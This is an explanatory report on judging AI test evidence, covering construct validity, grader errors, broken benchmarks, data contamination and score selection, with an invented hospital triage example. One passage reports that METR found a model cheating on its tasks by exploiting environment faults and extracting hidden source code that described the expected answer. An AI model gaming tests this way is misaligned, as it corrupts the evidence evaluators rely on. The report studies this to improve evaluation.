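# How much confidence test evidence for AI systems deserves

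## What a completed test does and does not show

Organisations test AI systems to decide whether to release them, buy them or keep using them. A tester gives the system a set of inputs, checks each output against a rule for what counts as correct, and reports how often the system succeeded. The resulting figure describes the system's performance on the test inputs, and anyone who relies on it has to infer how the system will handle the inputs it receives later. Research on that inference draws on educational and psychological measurement, safety engineering and statistics.

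There is still little agreement on how to test AI systems. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated tests of language models. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) still invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

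### Basic terms

A *claim* is a statement about a system that a tester wants a test to support. It includes the conditions of use, the definition of failure and the tolerable failure rate. A *test case* is one input or task for the system, with a rule for judging the outcome. The *grader* is the program, person or other AI model that applies that rule.

A system's *configuration* is the exact version of everything that shapes its behaviour: the model, its prompts (written instructions), tools, settings, safeguards, data and harness. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs the test. Changing any part of the configuration creates a new one, even if the product's name stays the same.

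*Confidence* here means the strength of belief that the evidence warrants, which may differ from how sure anyone feels. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, by NSCAI, a US advisory commission on AI and national security, takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international standard, under which greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds. Statisticians use the word "confidence" more narrowly. A 95% confidence level attached to a failure rate accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases.

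Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes a test from an evaluation. A test checks one specific function against pass/fail criteria. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Tests usually help verify that a system meets its specification, while evaluations usually help validate that it meets the user's needs. A system can therefore pass every test in its specification and still not do what the user needs.

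### An invented example

In this invented example, a hospital has an AI assistant that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones for staff. The developers tested the assistant once, on 300 urgent messages made from 60 templates with five wordings each. An AI grader recorded no misses (urgent messages that the assistant didn't flag). The developers claim that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages.

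The hospital receives about 40 urgent messages a day, or 14,600 a year. If the assistant missed 1 in 1,000, it would fail to flag about 15 a year, or one every 25 days. At 1 in 100, it would miss 146 a year, or about two every five days. The test included only as many urgent messages as the hospital receives in seven and a half days.

### The step from passing to behaving well

The hospital would like to reason that the assistant passed its tests and will therefore behave acceptably in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a way of examining such steps, the argument-based account of validity, which it takes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The analyst writes down the proposed interpretation of the score and the assumptions it needs, then weighs the evidence for and against those assumptions. The hospital's reasoning needs at least eight:

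1. The test measured the property that matters, and the grader scored it correctly. The hospital cares about urgency as a clinician would judge it, and the developers' zero is the verdict of an AI model.
2. The assistant had not met the test messages, their answers or close copies during training or tuning.
3. The test cases and test conditions match those of use, so that 60 templates can stand for whatever patients write.
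4. The assistant behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that someone is testing it.
5. The test had enough cases to support a rate as low as 1 in 1,000, even though five wordings of one template may carry little more information than one.
6. Another run would give the same result. The developers ran the test once, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that a single success may reflect luck.
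7. The hospital runs the same configuration that the developers tested.
8. The testers had enough access to find failures and enough freedom to report them.

Strong evidence for seven of these does not make up for a lack of evidence for the eighth. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging the separate judgements into one risk score, because the average can hide a serious weakness.

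There is a further difficulty when the evidence comes from several studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported conclusions may fail to form a chain at all. If Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, then

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that runs C₁ and then C₂. His hypothetical case comes from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the question arrives with its source texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos that a database-searching product drafts. Both findings are sound. But suppose the product overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search for missing cases. One memo in five then leaves the firm with a serious defect, which neither study looked for.

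Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucination, meaning invented content, based on how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which Reynolds cites, found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The combination can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. To predict the final memo from the score, an analyst needs

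P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

with the sum running over the possible draft outcomes d. A study of lawyers' reviewing usually supplies P(Z | D), which leaves out the score. The analyst can substitute it if the score has no bearing on the success of review once the draft outcome is fixed. That condition breaks if high-scoring systems make more fluent errors and reviewers trust them more. Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory already has room for all this. His own addition is a procedure for comparing what one study ends with and what the next one starts from, and it seems worth having, because different organisations often produce the two studies.

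### Why completion supports none of the assumptions

A completed test shows that the testers finished their work. The developers' record of 300 cases run, 300 graded and no misses would look the same if the grader could not recognise a miss, or if the assistant had seen the templates in training, so it gives no reason to rule out either possibility.

The passes are evidence, but they fit more than one description. Reynolds illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up property of things that are either already examined and green or not yet examined and blue. The two descriptions imply different colours for the next emerald. Similarly, the hospital's 300 passes fit "the assistant recognises urgent messages" and "the assistant recognises messages like these 60 templates" equally well. Testing another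 thousand messages from the same templates would not show which description is correct.

Formal documentation can also be complete without showing that a claim is well supported. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim about a system is true. According to the IEEE abstract for an earlier edition of 15026-2, the standard on assurance cases, the standard requires a claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirement on their quality. A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights with long experience of technology risk assessments reports that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. That is one practitioner's opinion, but the standard's terms allow this outcome. Accurate records may not be enough either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*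 (2026) points out that people can measure something consistently, report it correctly and still lack support for a claim they did not collect the data to test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that system cards, the documents AI developers publish about their models, present observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions but rarely explain how one leads to the other.

A tester might hope to avoid the inference by testing everything. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February of that year, gives five reasons why "comprehensive" testing is no longer feasible for many AI components:

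- Model outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in input can change the output.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameter spaces have very many dimensions.
- Outputs depend in complex ways on the training data.

Rapid configuration changes also make testing harder, because the system may have changed by the time the test ends. The guidebook contrasts machine learning with aircraft. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's performance can change sharply near the speed of sound, and they can plan tests around that. For most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where performance will change sharply, and failures can occur intermittently among inputs that the system otherwise handles well. Testing a few points and interpolating between them therefore tends to make the system look more predictable than it is. The Department of Defense concludes that such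 systems will typically need separate tests of average and worst-case performance. It wrote for military test teams, but the five reasons are not specific to weapons. For example, a hospital template that passes in five wordings may fail in a sixth.

Since nobody can test everything, what testers look for matters. Dstl advises them to seek evidence against the system as well as for it, by trying to make it misbehave, and adds that a team that finds no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough. This is only a rule of thumb, since a good system could get through a modest test without failing. Still, the developers' report of zero misses means little until the hospital knows whether anyone tried to cause one.

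### Unsupported claims and false claims

None of this shows that the assistant misses more than 1 urgent message in 1,000, and it may well miss fewer. Reynolds recommends recording each inference as *supported* if the evidence meets a stated standard, *defeated* if specific evidence counts against it, or *unresolved* if the relevant evidence is missing or too imprecise. The developers' claim is unresolved. To defeat it, the hospital would need evidence of its own, such as a miss rate in live traffic well above the claimed rate. One missed message would not be enough, because the claim allows for some.

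If the claim is false, the developers have to change the assistant or the hospital has to stop relying on it. If the claim is unsupported, someone can collect the missing evidence, or the developers can make a narrower claim that the existing evidence supports.

Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers of advanced AI to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and should halt development where the justification is inadequate. They also think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so their rule would often require a halt. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) assume that no system is free of risk. They ask whether the known remaining risks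 and the risks that come from limited understanding are, together, within what the user can tolerate.

The stakes explain much of the difference, and the hospital can apply the same reasoning. An unsupported claim about the flags would do little harm if nurses read every message within the hour anyway, but it could lead to a patient's death if unflagged messages wait until Monday.

### The parts of a testable claim

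"Fewer than 1 miss in 1,000" is not yet a claim that anyone can test, because it leaves most of its terms open. A full claim has six parts. The hospital might fill them in as follows:

| Part | A possible entry for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version, prompt, settings and connecting software installed at the hospital on a stated date |
| Population of inputs | Every message sent through the patient portal that two clinicians would independently call urgent, in any language |
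| Conditions | Live operation at ordinary and peak load, over the next six months |
| Definition of failure | No flag within ten minutes of arrival |
| Tolerable rate | Fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 urgent messages |
| Confidence wanted | 95% |

Testers should fix all six before they see any results. A team that defines failure afterwards can choose a definition that lets the system pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to acknowledge what they leave out. It treats preregistration as best practice, in which the team agrees its objectives and methods, and has its experiments reviewed and approved, before it starts testing the model.

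Reynolds describes an evaluation by five fields (object, population, conditions, outcome and period) and insists that the population be a rule for admitting cases. The population is the easiest of these to obscure with a familiar word. "Urgent messages", for example, fits both the developers' templates and the hospital's inbox, but gives no way to check that the two match. Dstl adds that the inputs to expect in operation include those that arrive when a neighbouring component fails and those from people attacking the system. For the hospital, these might be a message cut in half by a faulty web form or one from a patient who has learned which words bring a quick reply. The claim does not cover messages outside the declared population. In the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, the main claim about any system holds only while the system operates within its defined scope.

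The definition of failure also needs care because an assistant that flagged every message would never miss an urgent one. It would meet the developers' claim but be useless, so the hospital needs a companion claim about false alarms. It may also want to distinguish between kinds of miss, since a late flag on a chest-pain message could do more harm than a missing flag on a request for a repeat prescription that runs out tomorrow.

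The hospital's own circumstances determine what failure rate it can tolerate and how much confidence it wants, and a test can't supply either. Both are needed to work out how many cases to test, using the confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. In 2021, Dstl described how much confidence is enough for a given level of risk as an unanswered question.

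### What evaluators have yet to settle

Published evaluations often lack even the first parts of such a claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that tests leading AI models, made the point in a research post that Quality Digest (2026) reprinted in January. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurements are valid. They give no count, so "many" is the judgement of an experienced testing body and not a survey result. Their list of open questions, which they call non-exhaustive, falls under three headings:

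- *Validity of the measurement.* How can evaluators show that a test measures the intended concept? How far do results carry over to other settings, and do tests before deployment predict what happens after it? How should evaluators build and grade benchmarks, and detect overlap between test and training data? When can they rely on AI graders, or on a model's reasoning and internal activations?
- *Interpretation of results.* How should evaluators express uncertainty, choose human or other non-AI baselines, compare models or combine results, and decide which details to report?
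- *Measurement in the field.* How can researchers measure the effects of a system, and of its safeguards, on real outcomes over time? How should they bring in users, subject experts and the public?

Several of these apply directly to the hospital, whose developers used an AI grader, gave no baseline and measured nothing in the field. A baseline would be especially useful because the hospital may not know how many urgent messages its staff miss when they sort the inbox by hand.

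## Check that the test measures the right thing and scores it correctly

The developers' record of 300 passes could mislead the hospital in two ways. The messages may have tested something other than recognizing urgency, such as spotting alarming words. Or the grader may have recorded misses as passes. Each possibility needs its own check, because a grader can score every answer correctly on a test that measures the wrong thing.

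### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of the property, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. Scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and differ from those on tests of other properties (discriminant validity).

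A test can measure less than its name suggests, as with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or only because it reasons badly.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning group was 0.15 higher than with the bias group (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report the accuracy score more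 often, and it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. If a new model has a higher accuracy score, buyers may therefore be getting better reasoning and no less bias.

There are limits to what correlations can show. Nobody has a validated test of bias to compare BBQ with, and "bias" may cover several things that need not be correlated. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. BBQ accuracy may therefore follow general ability more than reasoning in particular, though that would still not make it a measure of bias. The same method can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more closely with other benchmarks of that behaviour than with any measure of ability.

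The hospital can apply the same idea without running 53 models. It could write a keyword filter that flags any message containing phrases such as "chest pain" or "can't breathe", and run it on the developers' 300 messages. If the filter also passes, the test can't distinguish an assistant that recognises urgency from one that spots words. Simple programs sometimes do surprisingly well on published benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a preprint study of ten popular benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. The study found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks and flawed scoring in seven.

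Benchmarks often have weak evidence of construct validity, which means that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Classifying the papers also required judgement. When second reviewers read 46 of them, their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

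Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an example of better practice. Its makers stated both the property they wanted to measure (informal mathematical reasoning) and the task, and wrote the problems from scratch. They noticed that arithmetic slips could hide sound reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths but find its link to "logical reasoning" less clear, so the same scores can support a claim about school maths without supporting one about logical reasoning.

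They also advise benchmark makers to measure the parts of a property separately. Urgency has parts too. Patients with chest pain, suicidal thoughts or a bad reaction to a new drug all need a quick reply, but the signs in their messages are very different. If only one of the 60 templates is about suicide, a single miss rate for the whole test gives the hospital almost no information about patients with suicidal thoughts.

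### Wrong answer keys and faulty test cases

A test can measure the right property and still score some correct answers as wrong. The clearest evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where a program grades the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in public software projects. The model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, so it was better checked than most benchmarks.

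It still had many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. They found serious flaws in the tests or the descriptions of at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a new function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.
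- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a problem with a faulty test is hard to solve consistently. The flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

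OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed those tasks under human supervision, and this review found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review, so this audit could also have missed faults.

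Another drawback of starting from failures is that it mostly finds tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient produce passes, which people seldom investigate. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for lenient tests, and the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Broken tasks do seem to produce passes. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. The model may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed the unstated details, or seen the solutions in training.

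Tests written by experts can also contain such errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a higher final count. The 12 June update addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12. Any score from before the update therefore reflects both mathematical ability and agreement with a faulty problem set.

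In the hospital's case, the answer key is the label "urgent" on each of the developers' messages. Two clinicians could relabel the 60 templates in an afternoon without seeing the developers' labels. A wrong label would affect all five wordings of its template. If the mislabelled message was routine, the assistant got credit for a false alarm.

### Errors by the grader

A grader may misjudge the output even when the test cases are sound. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full records of 496 tasks from four families of benchmarks for agents that use software tools. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. The rate ranged from 9.8% on one benchmark to 30.5% on another. Even among benchmarks that graded by fixed rules, one had an error rate of 20%.

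The grading errors included both false failures and false passes. In one task from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user cancelled two bookings and asked for the total cost of the remaining flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grading program recorded a failure because it looked for the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed them to a human without making the returns. The program recorded a pass because the database matched its expected final state.

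Of the 11 disputed verdicts among the 112 τ²-Bench tasks, eight were false failures and three were false passes. Because these errors partly cancel out, correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by only five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points. Someone comparing average scores might accept that error, but the hospital can't, because its claim concerns rare failures and a false failure elsewhere doesn't help a patient whose message went unflagged.

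One benchmark in the audit, LiveMCPBench, used an AI model as its grader. Over 23 runs of the same 95 tasks in the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In each run, the grader wrote new criteria for every task, so two runs could judge the same behaviour by different standards. But the agent also behaved differently from run to run, and the experiment did not separate the two sources of variation. To measure the grader's variation alone, the testers would have to grade one saved set of outputs repeatedly.

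Vaghasiya and colleagues have a stake in these results, since they also introduce their own benchmark, which they report agrees with experts 95.5% of the time. The audit used one agent per benchmark, and the figures might differ for other agents. Their design principle still seems sensible. A program checks every fact that the software can verify, and an AI model judges only matters such as tone and cannot overrule the program. This would suit the hospital well, because a program can check the system's log to see whether a flag appeared within ten minutes, without an AI grader.

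### When experts disagree

Deciding whether a message is urgent requires judgement, and qualified people may disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented patient messages on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a usual minimum.

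The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where the hospital would most want agreement. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different clinical priorities. One put safety first, one gave more weight to keeping the patient engaged, and one to the patient's culture. The average of such ratings may match no psychiatrist's view. Three people are too few to show how common this is in the profession, but their ratings show that training and a shared guide do not guarantee agreement.

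This exposes a weakness in the hospital's own draft claim, which covers only messages that two clinicians would independently call urgent. The assistant could therefore miss every message that one clinician calls urgent and the other calls routine, and still meet the claim. The hospital could widen the claim to cover messages that *either* clinician calls urgent, but that would cause more false alarms. At the least, it should count the disputed messages and report how the assistant handled them.

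Raw percentages of agreement can hide the problem when failures are rare. Suppose two clinicians grade the same 1,000 outputs and each records 20 misses, but only five are the same ones. They agree on those five and on 965 passes, which is 97%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two fixed raters who sort every case into categories, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

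Two people who each marked 2% of cases at random would agree 96.08% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). The two clinicians agreed 97% of the time, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. It is low because they seldom marked the same cases.

Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when three or more raters sort every case into categories, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing or the number of raters varies. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 when the result decides whether a system goes into use, but these thresholds are not an established standard. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that he surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement, though he chose the papers to illustrate common faults rather than at random.

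High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Two AI graders built on the same model may misread the same message in the same way, and the hospital's grader might miss the same things as the assistant it grades. Caban advises drawing AI graders from different model families. Comparing the graders' scores with human judgements also helps.

### How a scoring rule can decide the result

A test result can depend on how the testers score it, even when everyone agrees on what happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent harness. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow.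 In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR scored the same runs under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

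How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. But that rule may underestimate dangerous abilities, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Testers should settle the rule in advance, along with the rest of the claim.

The hospital faces smaller versions of the same choice. A flag might arrive after eleven minutes, a flag might appear on the wrong patient's record, or the software might time out before the assistant reads the message. Under the hospital's ten-minute definition, the late flag and the timeout are both failures. A developer who dropped timeouts as "invalid runs" would report a lower miss rate for the same assistant. The definition doesn't cover a flag on the wrong record, so the hospital should decide how to score that before testing.

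### Checking the grader and correcting the rate

Suppose the assistant writes staff a short note about each message, and the developers use an AI grader to judge whether the note flags the message as urgent. The grader might wrongly accept a note that mentions chest tightness but recommends a routine reply. The hospital can check for such errors in four steps.

1. *Read passes as well as failures.* The developers recorded no failures, so any mistake that favours the assistant must be among the passes. A random sample is a start, but it gives limited assurance. If clinicians read 60 of the 300 passes and find nothing wrong, as many as 13 false passes could still remain among the other 240 at 95% confidence. With a test this small, it would be better to read all 300.
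2. *Grade the sample twice.* Two clinicians work separately, without seeing the AI grader's verdicts or each other's. The hospital then calculates their chance-corrected agreement and sets aside the disputed cases for separate reporting.
3. *Estimate how many real misses the grader catches.* Ordinary test results may contain too few misses for this. The testers can instead collect or write outputs that clinicians agree are misses, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the grader identifies. These planted misses should vary in subject, language and wording, because a grader may catch the obvious ones and overlook the rest.
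4. *Correct the rate.* If the assistant's true miss rate is *p* and the grader catches a share *s* of real misses, then the grader records misses at a rate of *s* × *p*. Dividing the recorded rate by *s* gives the true rate.

This simple correction assumes that the grader never records a miss where there was none. If it does so at a rate *f*, the formula becomes

*p* = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

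Setting *f* to zero gives the higher and therefore more cautious estimate of *p*, as long as the recorded rate is below *s*.

Dividing zero by *s* still gives zero, so the hospital has to apply the correction to the confidence bound. For no recorded misses in 300 independent cases, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.99%. If the grader catches four misses in five, *s* is 0.8, and the bound on the true rate becomes

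0.99% / 0.8 ≈ 1.24%.

With 14,600 urgent messages a year, the highest number of missed messages consistent with the test results rises from about 145 to about 181. The developers' claim implies at most about 15.

The figure of four in five is an estimate. If it came from a grader that caught 40 of 50 planted misses, the true share could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. At 67%, the bound would be about 1.5%. The correction also fails if the real misses are harder to recognise than the planted ones. If the grader catches every obvious miss in English but none in Polish, the hospital can't safely apply a single value of *s* to its whole inbox.

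## Check that the test data were kept apart from training and tuning

Sound labels and an accurate grader don't help much if developers had already used the test messages to train or tune the assistant. *Contamination* is the presence of test cases, their answers or close copies in training or tuning data. It raises scores because the system can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out.

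Contamination reduces the number of test cases that count as evidence. Suppose the developers had used 30 of their 60 templates as examples while adjusting the assistant's prompt. Passes on the 150 messages from those templates would be very weak evidence of how the assistant handles new messages, so only the other 150 would count. With no misses in 150 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 2.0%, twice the bound for all 300. At that rate, the assistant would miss about 289 messages a year.

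### How test cases leak

Leaks can happen before, during or between tests:

- *Copies in training data.* Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include published tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only this first stage of training, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were absent from their input.
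- *Paraphrases.* *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) counts "highly similar variants" of test tasks as contamination too. For the hospital, a sixth wording of a template in the tuning data could do nearly as much damage as an exact copy.
- *Training on the test's format.* A developer can train on material that resembles the test without using any test case. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.
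- *Looking answers up during the test.* A system with web access may find a published answer, and testers can be wrong about whether it has access. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the model was told that it had no internet connection, although the supposedly isolated environment had one.
- *Repeated tuning against the same held-out set.* A held-out set is data that developers keep back from training so that they can test on it. If they test a version, adjust it and test again on the same cases, they gradually fit the system to those cases.

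### Why reusing a held-out set inflates the score

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory behind the last of these. A score on a held-out set is a valid estimate of performance on new cases as long as the system is independent of the set. Once an engineer changes the system in response to a score, the next version depends partly on the cases in that set. The engineer will keep some changes that help in general and some that only happen to suit those cases. This is *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen without anyone training on a test case or meaning to cheat.

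In an extreme case, someone can inflate their result on a test using only the total scores of earlier attempts. Someone who knows nothing about a test of 300 yes-or-no questions fills in 100 answer sheets at random and learns only the total score of each. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which brings the average score to about 52.3%. They then answer each question by majority vote across the sheets. The vote scores about 68% on this test, but the same method would still be right only half the time on new questions. Submitting the best single sheet would have scored about 57%, so combining the sheets inflates the score more than choosing the best one.

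*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states that after *i* models, each designed with knowledge of the earlier scores, the false gain on a test of *N* cases can be on the order of √(*i*/*N*). Small tests therefore become unreliable with reuse much faster than large ones. For 100 models, the expression is 0.1 when *N* is 10,000 and 0.58 when *N* is 300.

In practice, the effect has usually been much smaller. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that developers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the first and 11–14% on the second, but according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of the fall came from differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that the models with better scores on the old sets also did better on the new ones. A study of about a hundred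 Kaggle machine-learning competitions, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), also found little overfitting. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some harm from overfitting in about 40% of tuning runs.

These results may not reassure the hospital. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that the effects were mild partly because a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit. The image benchmarks also had thousands of test cases. The hospital's assistant has only two possible answers, flag or no flag, and the developers' test had 300 cases from 60 templates.

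### Choosing the best of several variants

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody adjusts the system between tests. Suppose a developer measures ten equally good variants, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. (A test of 400 cases would give about that.) Luck puts some scores above 80% and some below, and the developer publishes the highest. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the published score is too high by about

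1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points.

The average excess is 1.1 points with two variants and 4.5 points with 50. It is smaller if the developer tests every variant on the same cases, because similar variants tend to pass and fail the same ones.

Developers can also get a perfect record by testing several assistants and reporting only the best result. An assistant that misses 1% of urgent messages has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a miss. If the developers tried ten such assistants, each on its own 300 messages, the chance that at least one would have a perfect record is about 40%. The developers report a single test of the assistant they sold. The hospital should ask how many other variants they tested and what happened to those results.

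Singh and colleagues found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, whose scores developers often cite. Some companies tested many private variants on the site and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To measure the benefit of publishing only the best of several scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies that the uncertainty intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still exploit the noise by publishing only the higher score.

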